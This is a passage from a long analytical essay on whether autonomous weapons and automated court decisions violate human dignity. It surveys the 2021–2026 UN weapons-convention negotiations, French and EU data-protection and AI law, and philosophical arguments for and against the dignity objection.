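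The second prohibition would protect the soldier on the hillside, because a weapon could not lawfully select him however accurate it was. In 2021 the Red Cross gave an ethical reason for this prohibition, to safeguard humanity, and a legal one, to uphold the rules that protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight.

Human Rights Watch wants a similar ban and more explicitly cites dignity as one of the grounds. Its 2025 report covers six human rights obligations and principles, including privacy and the right to a remedy, and gives dignity its own chapter. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that identify people through proxies such as weight, heat or sound would cause "digital dehumanization". Its dignity critique does not depend on the weapons making errors, so the organization holds that even flawless weapons would need prohibitions and regulations.

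But it is unclear whether dignity supports drawing the line at weapons that target people. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a tank with three soldiers inside. The Red Cross proposal could allow this, but the weapon would have to hold fire if the same soldiers were standing in a field. That difference makes sense if the objection is to classifying people as targets, because the weapon classified only a tank. If the objection is to killing without mercy or deliberation, it applies to the tank crew too, because nobody considered them as individuals and they had no chance to be spared. The practical reason supports the line better, because tanks are easier to recognise than fighters and civilians rarely drive them.

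Human Rights Watch also has to show how dignity can make something unlawful. It cites the preamble to the Covenant, which says that human rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". Lawyers use a preamble to interpret the articles that follow, but a state does not normally violate the preamble itself. Under Germany's constitution, by contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court could strike down a statute partly because it violated dignity. In international law, the dignity argument usually has to rely on another rule, such as the right to life, or on a new treaty.

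### The Geneva negotiations

Governments have mainly discussed such a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. At the Convention's review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing those negotiations.

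In 2023, the parties gave a group of governmental experts three years to agree on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the draft it worked from. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the amount of control may vary with the situation. Under that version, states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration, and make sure that someone can deactivate them in time.

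The draft does not use the word "dignity". It includes a version of the Martens clause and a call for states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". But the purpose of human judgement and control in the draft is to make sure that the weapons comply with international law, which already permits the enemy to kill the soldier on the hillside. A commander could give due regard to ethics and still send a machine after him. The draft would also restrict the weapons to military objects, which might protect him in practice, but the stated purpose of that restriction is to reduce harm to civilians.

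The wording on ethics was not guaranteed to stay in the text. Acheson reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) that in den Bosch described one of his changes as "detangling legal and ethical obligations". On 1 September 2026, a paragraph on human control still referred to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Two days later, in den Bosch circulated a revision. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records him saying that he had adjusted that paragraph to balance arguments from all sides.

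The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. States discussed it the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Panama regretted gaps in the report, including the absence of ethical considerations. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but did not name the delegations.

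The wording on control had changed too. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment". Italy's delegate said people exercise this control "directly or indirectly". On a generous interpretation, the captain who launches a weapon and goes to sleep might be exercising indirect control.

### Why some states resisted

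In these exchanges, the states that resisted stronger wording mostly objected to accepting any duty beyond existing law; they did not say that soldiers lack dignity. At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States both argued that existing law is enough. In September, Russia added that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

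According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). It also denied that these references require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. India wanted states to avoid stigmatising new technology, whereas Sparrow hoped a ban would create a similar stigma.

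Pakistan replied in March that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, rather than whether the proposed words already appear in the law of war. This is a good answer, since there would be no need for a new treaty that could only repeat the old ones. But the states that resisted have a stronger case when they deny that the existing law of war already forbids machines to kill lawful targets. If negotiators may not go beyond existing law, they can offer little to people who are lawful targets.

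When a text needs consensus, one determined state can remove a phrase that everyone else would accept, so we should not conclude that most governments rejected the dignity objection. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. This figure does not measure support for the objection, because a government can also want a treaty out of fear of unreliable weapons or a stronger neighbour's army.

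### The November 2026 compromise

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV wanted binding rules. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

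Negotiators announced a compromise on Saturday 21 November. States will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A group of experts will report in 2028. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

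If existing humanitarian law is the test, a weapon that reliably obeys it will probably fall into the second group. Opponents who think such a weapon still violates dignity would then have to rely on the Martens clause or persuade states to add a new prohibition.

Campaigners still invoke dignity outside the text. Before the conference, the director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition warned that the weapons could "undermine human dignity and civilian protection" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2026). Afterwards, the Red Cross repeated that states should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots but no firm commitment to rein them in*.

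### France's rule for judges

Rules about judging people by computer are much older than the debate on weapons. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 included one of the first. Its original Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human conduct on an automated profile of the person's personality. Officials and private bodies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

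The rule for courts has no exception for accurate profiles, so it looks more like a rule of principle than a safeguard against error. It also seems stricter than the Wisconsin decision in *Loomis*, which let a judge consider a risk score as long as the sentence had independent support. The law's first article required that computing not harm "human identity", human rights, privacy or liberty. The law did not mention dignity, but human identity is fairly close to what people mean when they object to being reduced to data.

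Still, the French rule covered personality profiles, not every use of a machine in judgment. A program that calculated the robber's sentence only from what he had done might have replaced his human judge without breaking this rule.

### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 turned a similar idea into a general right. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of them such as their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. The directive did not cover the state's activities in criminal law.

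The European Commission gave two reasons for the provision. In 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in important decisions about them, which they could lose if institutions looked only at their "data shadow". This reason is close to the dignity objection, because a person may want to take part even if the result will be the same. In 1992, the Commission raised a concern about accountability, warning that the output of sophisticated software can look so objective that officials give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility.

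Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but allows such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, which explains the article, stresses sound statistical methods, fewer errors and the prevention of discrimination. The regulation mentions dignity in a provision on employment, but not in Article 22.

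The exceptions would be hard to defend if every such decision violated an absolute constraint, because a company's need to process contracts quickly could not justify treating applicants as mere objects. Europe's lawmakers seem to have thought that an automated decision can be acceptable if the person can challenge it. That may be reasonable for a loan, but it may not be enough for a prison sentence. A separate 2016 directive covering the police and criminal justice authorities prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

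The word "solely" could have made these rules easy to avoid, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same distinction separates a captain who studies the evidence about a man from one who approves forty names without reading them.

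### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not protect soldiers from them. In courts, systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, count as high-risk under the Act. These systems will be subject to requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight once the relevant provisions take effect. Systems for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, do not count as high-risk.

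Recital 61 has the clearest statement about human judges: AI may support them but should not replace them, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". It cites the effects on democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial, and the risk of bias, error and opacity. A better machine might remove some of these risks. The commitment to human decisions sounds more permanent, but a recital guides interpretation and does not by itself create an enforceable right.

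Dignity has a larger role in the Act's prohibitions. The recitals describe the prohibited practices in general as contrary to human dignity, among other values. For example, the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality. The recitals give the presumption of innocence as the reason for this ban, and state that people should be judged on what they have actually done. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so it does not forbid every use of a risk score against a defendant like Loomis.

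Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, examined AI in judicial systems in her 2025 report to the General Assembly. She relies mainly on judicial independence and the right to a fair trial, which are closer to accountability than to dignity or accuracy. Independence matters even if the software is accurate, because a company or ministry that controls a court's software may gain influence over its judgments. But this gives the robber a complaint only if someone outside the court can influence the program. If judges designed and controlled it themselves, he would need another reason to insist that a judge sentence him.

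## Whether the argument is empty or assumes its conclusion

Suppose judges designed and controlled the program that gives the robber six years. His lawyer could not point to a mistake in the sentence or to outside interference, but she could still say that the court had violated his dignity. Critics suspect that "violated his dignity" would mean only that a machine should not have sentenced him.

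Some critics think that "dignity" adds nothing to the claim that an act is wrong. Others think the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, that only a human decision can respect a person. Still others think that if the argument worked, it would show that using rifles and artillery is wrong too. The first and third criticisms conflict, because an argument with no content could not show that using artillery is wrong.

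### A useless word

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medicine, where she thought the word meant no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. People who talk about dying with dignity, for example, often mean that patients should be free to refuse treatment that only prolongs their lives. Sharkey quotes Macklin's view that medicine could drop the word "without any loss of content". The psychologist Steven Pinker called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion" in "The Stupidity of Dignity", his 2008 response to a collection of essays from the US President's Council on Bioethics. He pointed out that people willingly give up their dignity, for instance when they have a colonoscopy.

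The philosopher Patrick Lin uses similar examples in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, adapted from his testimony to a 2015 UN meeting. He says that there is nothing dignified about going to the toilet, and that travellers let airport staff search them as if they were criminal suspects. But these examples are about dignity as composed bearing. A patient in a hospital gown may lose some composure, but she keeps all of her inherent worth, and a doctor who examines her with her consent does not disrespect her.

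Macklin's criticism is harder to answer. If we replace "dignity" with "autonomy", the objection to autonomous weapons fails, because any weapon that kills a man ends his autonomy. But if we replace it with "respect for persons", the argument hardly changes. The second premise is still the substantive, though possibly false, claim that a decision to kill someone respects him only if it meets some condition beyond being correct.

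### Birnbacher on inflated uses

Birnbacher brought the charge of emptiness to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2016. He objects to what he calls inflationary uses of the concept of dignity, not to the concept itself. Zając lists three such uses: applying dignity to the human species rather than to individuals, applying it to every immoral act rather than only to grave violations of basic rights, and using it to mark a taboo or express disgust as if that were an argument. In Birnbacher's view, someone who says that an act violates dignity seems to be justifying the verdict that it is wrong but "only reaffirms it".

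The complaint about the species is the easiest to answer. Sharkey points out that one can say each decision left to a machine violates the dignity of the individual it concerns. But she agrees that the word "dignity" is often vague. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its work with a weapons laboratory, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey asks what else the promise ruled out, since it might have covered all military research or only weapons that break the law of war.

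Birnbacher tentatively lists the rights that dignity implies. People have a right not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt, and not to be treated merely as a means, without their consent and at the risk of severe harm. They also have a right to some minimum of freedom, to help in severe need, and to a minimum quality of life with relief from suffering. If a machine kills the soldier on the hillside instantly, it does not humiliate him or prolong his suffering, and nobody is using him as a means. It ends his freedom, but a rifleman who shot him would too, so he has no complaint under this list that depends on his killer being a machine.

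Zając takes Birnbacher to imply that it would be nonsense for someone to say that his dignity was violated but none of his rights were. Zając is slightly more lenient: he does not automatically reject an argument that fails to name a violated right, but he thinks the failure substantially weakens it. It is fair to ask what right the weapon violates, but Birnbacher's list of rights cannot settle the question, because defenders of the objection claim that it omits a right.

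### Taking the word out

Zając's treatment of these arguments suggests that we can test each version of the objection by restating it without the word "dignity" and seeing what complaint is left.

Several versions of the dignity objection are really other objections. The charge that machines kill arbitrarily amounts to a prediction that they will break the law of war. Lin notes that people also appeal to dignity when they want somebody to answer for wrongful deaths and compensate the victims. This is the responsibility objection, and he suggests that simply assigning a responsible party might answer it, though perhaps unfairly to that party.

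Heyns feared that machines would always meet the minimum standard we expect of soldiers but could never exceed it, and that we might therefore give up hope for a better world. Zając treats this as a worry about how well armies will behave in the long run. The worry would be justified only if machines faced a limit that human soldiers did not, and even then armies could use machines until their soldiers overtook them. He deals similarly with the objection that machines always obey. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fight in a war they believe is unjust, and an army of machines would remove that obstacle for aggressors and dictators. Zając takes this danger seriously, but we can explain it without mentioning dignity.

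Other versions survive, since it still makes sense to say that the weapon kills people as though they were things, or that it does not know what a death is. Zając has to argue against these claims directly. He answers the charge of objectification by saying that soldiers attack their enemies as threats, not as objects. In his view, a threat forces others to defend themselves whatever else is true of him, and they often cannot acknowledge his worth until he surrenders or can no longer fight. This reply fits a man charging with a bayonet better than an army cook asleep in his barracks, whom the law also allows the enemy to kill.

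Zając says that the people who write the rules of war must fully appreciate the value of life, but those who merely obey the rules need not. On this view, a machine could obey the rules without appreciating the value of life. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that somebody should understand what the particular soldier being targeted stands to lose, since the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions knew nothing about him.

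Zając also asks what Heyns and Sparrow would have a soldier do, beyond obeying the law, to show the respect they want. He suspects the only answer is to show mercy from time to time, and mercy is the one consideration he thinks he cannot reduce to something else. In his view, a soldier can only attack or not attack an armed enemy who goes on fighting. But the way someone performs an act can make it more or less respectful. An employer can only keep or dismiss a worker, yet if he dismisses her by text message after twenty years, she has grounds to complain about the message as well as about losing her job.

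Macklin was largely right that we can do without the word "dignity", since most of the argument survives without it. But we lose an explanation. If we say only that the weapon did not know what a death is, we describe the killing without explaining why it wrongs the man or why that wrong should count for more than lives saved. The first premise, that every person has a worth nobody may trade, is supposed to explain both. The charge of emptiness is therefore most serious for the fourth premise, that the wrong is grave enough to forbid such decisions even where they would save lives. Someone who defends this premise only by saying that dignity cannot be outweighed has repeated it.

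### What the word might add

McCrudden accepts much of the criticism. In a 2008 article on how courts interpret dignity, he found that judges in different countries disagree widely about what it requires. But he identified a minimum core that they share: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect that worth and so must not treat people in certain ways, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. Perišić relies on this core in her survey of the debate on autonomous weapons, and connects it with Kant's idea of a worth that does not depend on a person's behaviour.

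The minimum core shows that the word "dignity" has some content, since a government that regarded some of its citizens as worthless would be denying that core. It also supports the first premise and the general idea behind the second, but it leaves open which ways of treating people it rules out. Perišić acknowledges that even if everyone agrees that dignity is the intrinsic value of human beings, it is still controversial whether somebody has infringed it in a given case.

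In his 2012 book on dignity, the philosopher Michael Rosen distinguishes inherent worth from something more specific, a right to respectful treatment, which people violate when they degrade or humiliate someone. Guards who make a prisoner crawl to his execution wrong him in a way that the execution alone would not. Pain and loss of freedom don't fully explain this wrong, so Rosen has a good answer to Pinker. His account is less useful to opponents of autonomous weapons, because the soldier on the hillside may never know that the weapon is there, and the officer who sent it may not have wished to humiliate anyone. Opponents would have to show that an attack can degrade someone who doesn't feel degraded, even when nobody intends to degrade him.

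Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that everyone holds. His account might explain why being killed by a machine would violate a person's dignity, if being killed by a lesser being is an insult. Pop objects in her ICRC post that, on this view, an animal, a bacterium or even a virus would violate a person's dignity by killing them, which she finds counterintuitive.

One reply is that choosing a machine to kill someone can degrade the victim even if the machine itself cannot. Under the Roman Empire, condemned people of high rank could usually expect exile or the sword, while courts threw humbler people to wild beasts, a death that was worse partly because it was degrading. The magistrate who chose this death insulted the victim, even though a lion's attack is not in itself an insult. If everyone now has high rank, nobody should have to die in a way meant for inferiors. However, the Romans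 used the beasts partly to degrade their victims in front of a crowd, whereas an officer who chooses a machine for its accuracy does not aim to degrade anyone.

Pop also asks why machines with artificial intelligence must rank below us. She suspects that we are guilty of speciesism if we simply stipulate that respect for our high rank forbids non-humans to kill us. We would be declaring ourselves the most valuable form of existence, and demanding to be treated accordingly, without explaining why.

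### Whether the second premise assumes the conclusion

Pop's suspicion leads to the charge that the argument is circular. An argument begs the question when nobody would have reason to accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion. It is not enough that the premises together imply the conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument. If the second premise meant only that a decision respects a person when a human being makes it, the argument would give nobody a reason to change their mind.

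To avoid this, defenders can look for cases without machines in which somebody makes the correct decision and still seems to wrong the person it concerns. Suppose a judge sleeps through a hearing and then happens to pass the right sentence. The defendant can fairly complain that nobody considered his case. This supports the demand for deliberation without relying on prejudice against machines. But like the mandatory death penalty, it does not show that a human must deliberate. A program that took account of every document in the file would have done better than the sleeping judge.

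We can examine each of the respect conditions in the same way.

| Respect condition | Support from cases without machines | Does this support call for a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats the person as an object | Slavery wrongs even a slave whose owner is kind | Only if sending a machine is itself a way of treating people as things |
| Whoever decides understands what a life is worth | We would not let a small child choose whom to kill, however well she chose | Yes, for as long as machines lack this understanding |
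| Whoever decides acts for the right reasons | A racist employer wrongs an applicant whom a fair employer would also have rejected | No, because the case shows only that bad reasons can wrong people |
| Killing remains a relation between persons | An apology has to come from the person who owes it | Yes, if killing is like apologising in this respect |
| The person has some hope of mercy | People under sentence of death may ask for a pardon | Yes, if only a human can grant mercy |
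| Somebody deliberates about the particular case | The sleeping judge, or a mandatory death sentence | No, because it calls for attention to the facts of the case |
| Somebody takes on the death as a moral cost | We think badly of an officer who orders deaths and never gives them another thought | Yes, but the officer who sends the machine can do this |
| A judge hears the defendant and answers for the verdict | Courts avoid trying people in their absence | In part, if only a person can blame someone |

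The example of the child is probably the most useful one for defenders of the objection. A gifted four-year-old might be able to sort photographs of soldiers from photographs of civilians without a mistake, but not yet know what death is. Most of us would be appalled if an army let her choose its targets, partly for her sake, because one day she will understand what she did. If we also feel that the army is wronging the people she picks, this cannot come from a prejudice in favour of human decisions, since she is human. So there is some independent support for demanding that whoever chooses the targets understand what death is. It is hard to say how much, because we cannot easily separate our concern for the targets from our concern for the child.

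The idea that killing must remain a relation between persons comes closer to assuming its conclusion. Some acts do lose their point unless a particular person performs them. A widow might reasonably reject an apology that a company's software had composed and sent, because an apology is supposed to express somebody's regret. Punishment is similar if its purpose is to communicate blame, so the demand for a human judge has some independent support. But a soldier who shoots an enemy is usually trying to stop him, not to tell him anything. Someone who thinks that killing in war must still be a relation between persons needs a reason that would persuade people who are not already troubled by autonomous weapons.

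The demand that somebody take on a moral burden is not circular, but it may not exclude the machines. Heller (2023) reports a strong version, on which a combatant who decides to use lethal force must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. An officer can suffer over the people her machine has killed, so the first requirement can be met even when a machine is used. The second would also rule out remote-controlled drones, because their pilots do not risk sacrifice.

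### Rifles, shells and war dogs

Even if autonomous weapons violate dignity, other weapons may violate it at least as much. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, Saxton (2016) asks whether First World War infantrymen killed in the mud by machine-gun fire died with substantially more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous machine guns would. He concludes that a weapon does not violate dignity just because it is autonomous.

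Saxton prefers to examine each weapon separately as engineers develop it. He points out that more than 30 countries already use autonomous defences under human supervision, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun might be able to select and attack targets by itself, but a commander would still have to decide to deploy it. He thinks autonomy threatens dignity mainly by changing how operators relate to their weapons, as they may feel less responsible for the destruction that follows.

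Lin asks why a machine's clean shot would be undignified if a human may lawfully kill a man by blowing his body apart. He observes that nobody expects a bullet or a guided missile to respect its target, or even a dog in war, although dogs are conscious and, in his view, closer to human thought than machines are. He considers it a category mistake to hold machines to a standard that assumes a capacity for moral respect.

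These comparisons are partly beside the point, because the objection is about how somebody makes the decision, not how much the wound hurts or how it looks. Its defenders also don't have to blame the machine. An employer who hires people by their star signs can be unfair to applicants, although a horoscope cannot. Similarly, an officer might fail to respect the people her weapon kills even though the weapon is incapable of respect or disrespect.

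Comparing autonomous weapons with artillery is more damaging to the dignity argument. A rule that someone must consider each potential victim individually would forbid much ordinary artillery fire. If defenders require only that someone know people will die and understand what this means, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon meets the condition as well as an artillery crew does. It is hard to find a condition that the crew meets and the officer does not without saying that a machine must not choose the target.

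Sharkey describes three possible answers to the question of whether autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not. The first is that war itself violates dignity, whatever the weapons. The second is that any weapon that causes extreme suffering or humiliation violates it, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The third is that death by algorithm crosses a moral line of its own, because machines cannot value the lives they take. Only the third makes autonomous weapons a special case. Sharkey thinks it is unclear which answer is right, and this is one reason she advises campaigners not to rely only on dignity.

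She also tries out the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Autonomous weapons would threaten at least four of them: living a life of normal length, moving freely, developing emotionally without being stunted by fear, and having control over one's environment. That is a serious charge, but an army that shelled a town for a month would threaten the same four. Sharkey thinks the most convincing reason to ban the weapons is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether the harm to civilians is excessive. She sees no good reason to expect programming or training to give them the moral understanding they would need.

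Failing to respect the people killed may still be a fault of autonomous weapons even if artillery shares it. But a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and permits artillery has to rest on some difference between them. A pacifist can accept that the argument counts against all weapons, but most of the campaigners and lawyers who use it are not pacifists.

Human beings commit the clearest violations of dignity in war, such as rape, torture and the deliberate humiliation of prisoners. Zając finds it hard to imagine machines being as cruel, since they could not carry out some of the worst human practices at all. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons for the sake of dignity should therefore count the indignities that these weapons might prevent. One can answer that armies should discipline their soldiers rather than replace them, but armies have had a very long time to try this, and soldiers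 still commit such acts.

### Whether soldiers have a complaint

Birnbacher also limits the argument. He thinks autonomous weapons might violate the dignity of the civilians they threaten, whether as direct targets or incidental victims, but not that of soldiers. He calls soldiers "part of the game" because they attack others and so can be attacked themselves. If he is right, someone could apply the argument to attacks that endanger civilians without condemning everything soldiers do to each other. But the soldier on the hillside would then have no dignity-based complaint, and defenders of the objection would lose the case that best separates it from worries about accuracy.

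Zając finds Birnbacher's article extremely useful but thinks he is wrong about soldiers. The enemy may blamelessly kill a combatant, but not in just any way. Soldiers may not kill by treachery, such as pretending to surrender and then opening fire. They may not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and Zając gives glass projectiles as an example of a prohibited weapon. They also may not kill in the rare cases where a death would clearly serve no military purpose. A soldier killed in one of these ways has a grievance even if his enemies could lawfully have shot him a minute earlier.

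Perišić adds that if dignity is the intrinsic value of every human being, soldiers have it too, and that soldiers who face machines are the weaker and more vulnerable party. In a 2014 presentation that Zając quotes, Heyns went further and said that when force is used, the right to dignity mainly protects the people targeted rather than those harmed incidentally.

Zając's reply shows that a lawful target can have a complaint about the manner of his death, but not that being killed by a machine is grounds for one. In his examples, the killers betray the victim's trust, make him suffer needlessly or kill him for nothing, and a quick shot from an accurate machine need not do any of these. Opponents of the weapons need a different kind of case, in which the only thing wrong is how somebody reached the decision. The lack of an established rule of this kind is only weak evidence against them, since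 the people who wrote the law of war could assume that humans would decide whom to shoot.

### The idealised human

In his 2023 article, Heller argues that the whole debate rests on a bad comparison, because critics measure machines against an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. He collects evidence that real soldiers fall far short of this, especially in combat.

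This is mainly a criticism of people who expect humans to obey the law of war better than machines. But it also weakens the claim that respect requires the person who kills to actually deliberate or appreciate the value of a life, since human soldiers often do neither.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), published in the Harvard National Security Journal, where his article had appeared. They say they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on humans in war being even mostly good. They add that few opponents think a killer must risk his own life. In their view, the law of war suits flawed humans because people designed it with human abilities and limitations in mind, and it matters that machines are not human even though humans are far from ideal.

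Their disagreement is clearest over reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing exactly whom they might hit. Heller uses it to show that human soldiers, too, can be somewhat removed from any decision about a particular target. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who does this still understands what a human target is and can take responsibility for the violence. Their reply relies on the soldier's capacity to understand, whatever he is thinking as he fires, so it is consistent with their low opinion of human conduct in war.

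Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of idealising machines. As evidence of how well machines recognise things, he cited one company's claim of 94.78% accuracy and another's that its product could identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty. They traced the second figure to a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Recognition is much harder on a battlefield, because fighters hide, bad weather obscures the view and the enemy may tamper with the data. They also describe Project Maven, an American system that helps find and propose targets, in which one operator may approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

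In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agrees that states should not trust companies' claims about their own products, but he denies that his argument requires a perfect machine. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state shows that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in crowded cities. He also argues that armies can prepare machines for combat more realistically than people, because no exercise can give a soldier a real fear of death and a machine has no fear to overcome.

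Heller also accuses his opponents of assuming their conclusion. He says they "simply assert" that complying with the law of war always requires human judgment, without explaining why. He argues that most of the law's central distinctions depend on what people visibly do. A soldier who privately wants to surrender is still a target until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller accepts that some cases do require human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

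This is a strong reply to the claim that machines could never follow the rules, but Schwarz and Renic also hold that killing is morally meaningful only for humans, and that a machine that cannot understand this meaning must not choose whom to kill. Evidence about how well machines recognise tanks or white flags could not refute that. But someone who does not already oppose the weapons may ask why the meaning a killing has for the killer should matter to the person who dies, and Schwarz and Renic do not say.

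## Refusing a more accurate machine at the cost of lives

Schwarz and Renic hold that only a being that understands death may choose whom to kill. If so, an army must refuse a machine that chooses more accurately than its soldiers do. The soldiers will then continue to kill some people by mistake whom the machine would have spared. Under the fourth premise of the dignity argument, the army should refuse the machine despite these deaths.

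### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose "ethical governor" Asaro criticised, expects machines to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six of his reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target has not been clearly identified. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and leave out fear and anger. It can avoid the habit, common under stress, of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed team, it could also report soldiers who break the rules, which might deter some of them.

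Most of these are predictions, as Arkin acknowledges. The one about stress looks weaker now that so much software learns from examples, because it can make a similar mistake by matching an unfamiliar scene to the closest example in its training data.

Arkin uses a survey of American troops in Iraq to show how low the human standard is. An Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006 (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

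These answers are alarming, but they provide little evidence about killing. Wood (2007) explains in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that the survey counted theft, needless property damage, and hitting or kicking as mistreatment. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that the troops who had bad thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of the third or more who said they would allow torture in some circumstances, but it cannot be true of the 10%, who were reporting what they had done.

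*Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* reports that 80 of 4,645 American soldiers (1.7%) said they had been responsible for a noncombatant's death on the deployment under study. Among the 2,299 who had deployed before, 294 (12.8%) said the same of an earlier deployment. "Responsible" could cover a murder, a mistake or a lawful attack aimed at someone else, so we can't tell how many of these noncombatants a machine would have spared.

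Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an earlier study by Warner and colleagues in which leaders discussed short ethical cases with their troops midway through a deployment, and self-reported unethical behaviour fell. Not everyone who knows how badly soldiers can err agrees with Arkin. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes about his Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and argues for human judgement.

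Arkin's (2015) proposal for autonomous weapons is more cautious than his opponents sometimes suggest. He wants armies to use them only alongside soldiers, for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and only in wars between states, where they will meet fewer civilians. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can spare civilians, and says he is not averse to a ban if they cannot. He points out that Human Rights Watch has treated using precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, and he thinks the same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch can answer that a person still aims a precision-guided bomb, but it then has to explain why human aiming matters more than the civilian lives that precision was meant to protect.

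### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many civilians autonomous weapons and human crews kill in similar conditions. The available evidence is limited to a few incidents, some laboratory tests and studies of software that advises people.

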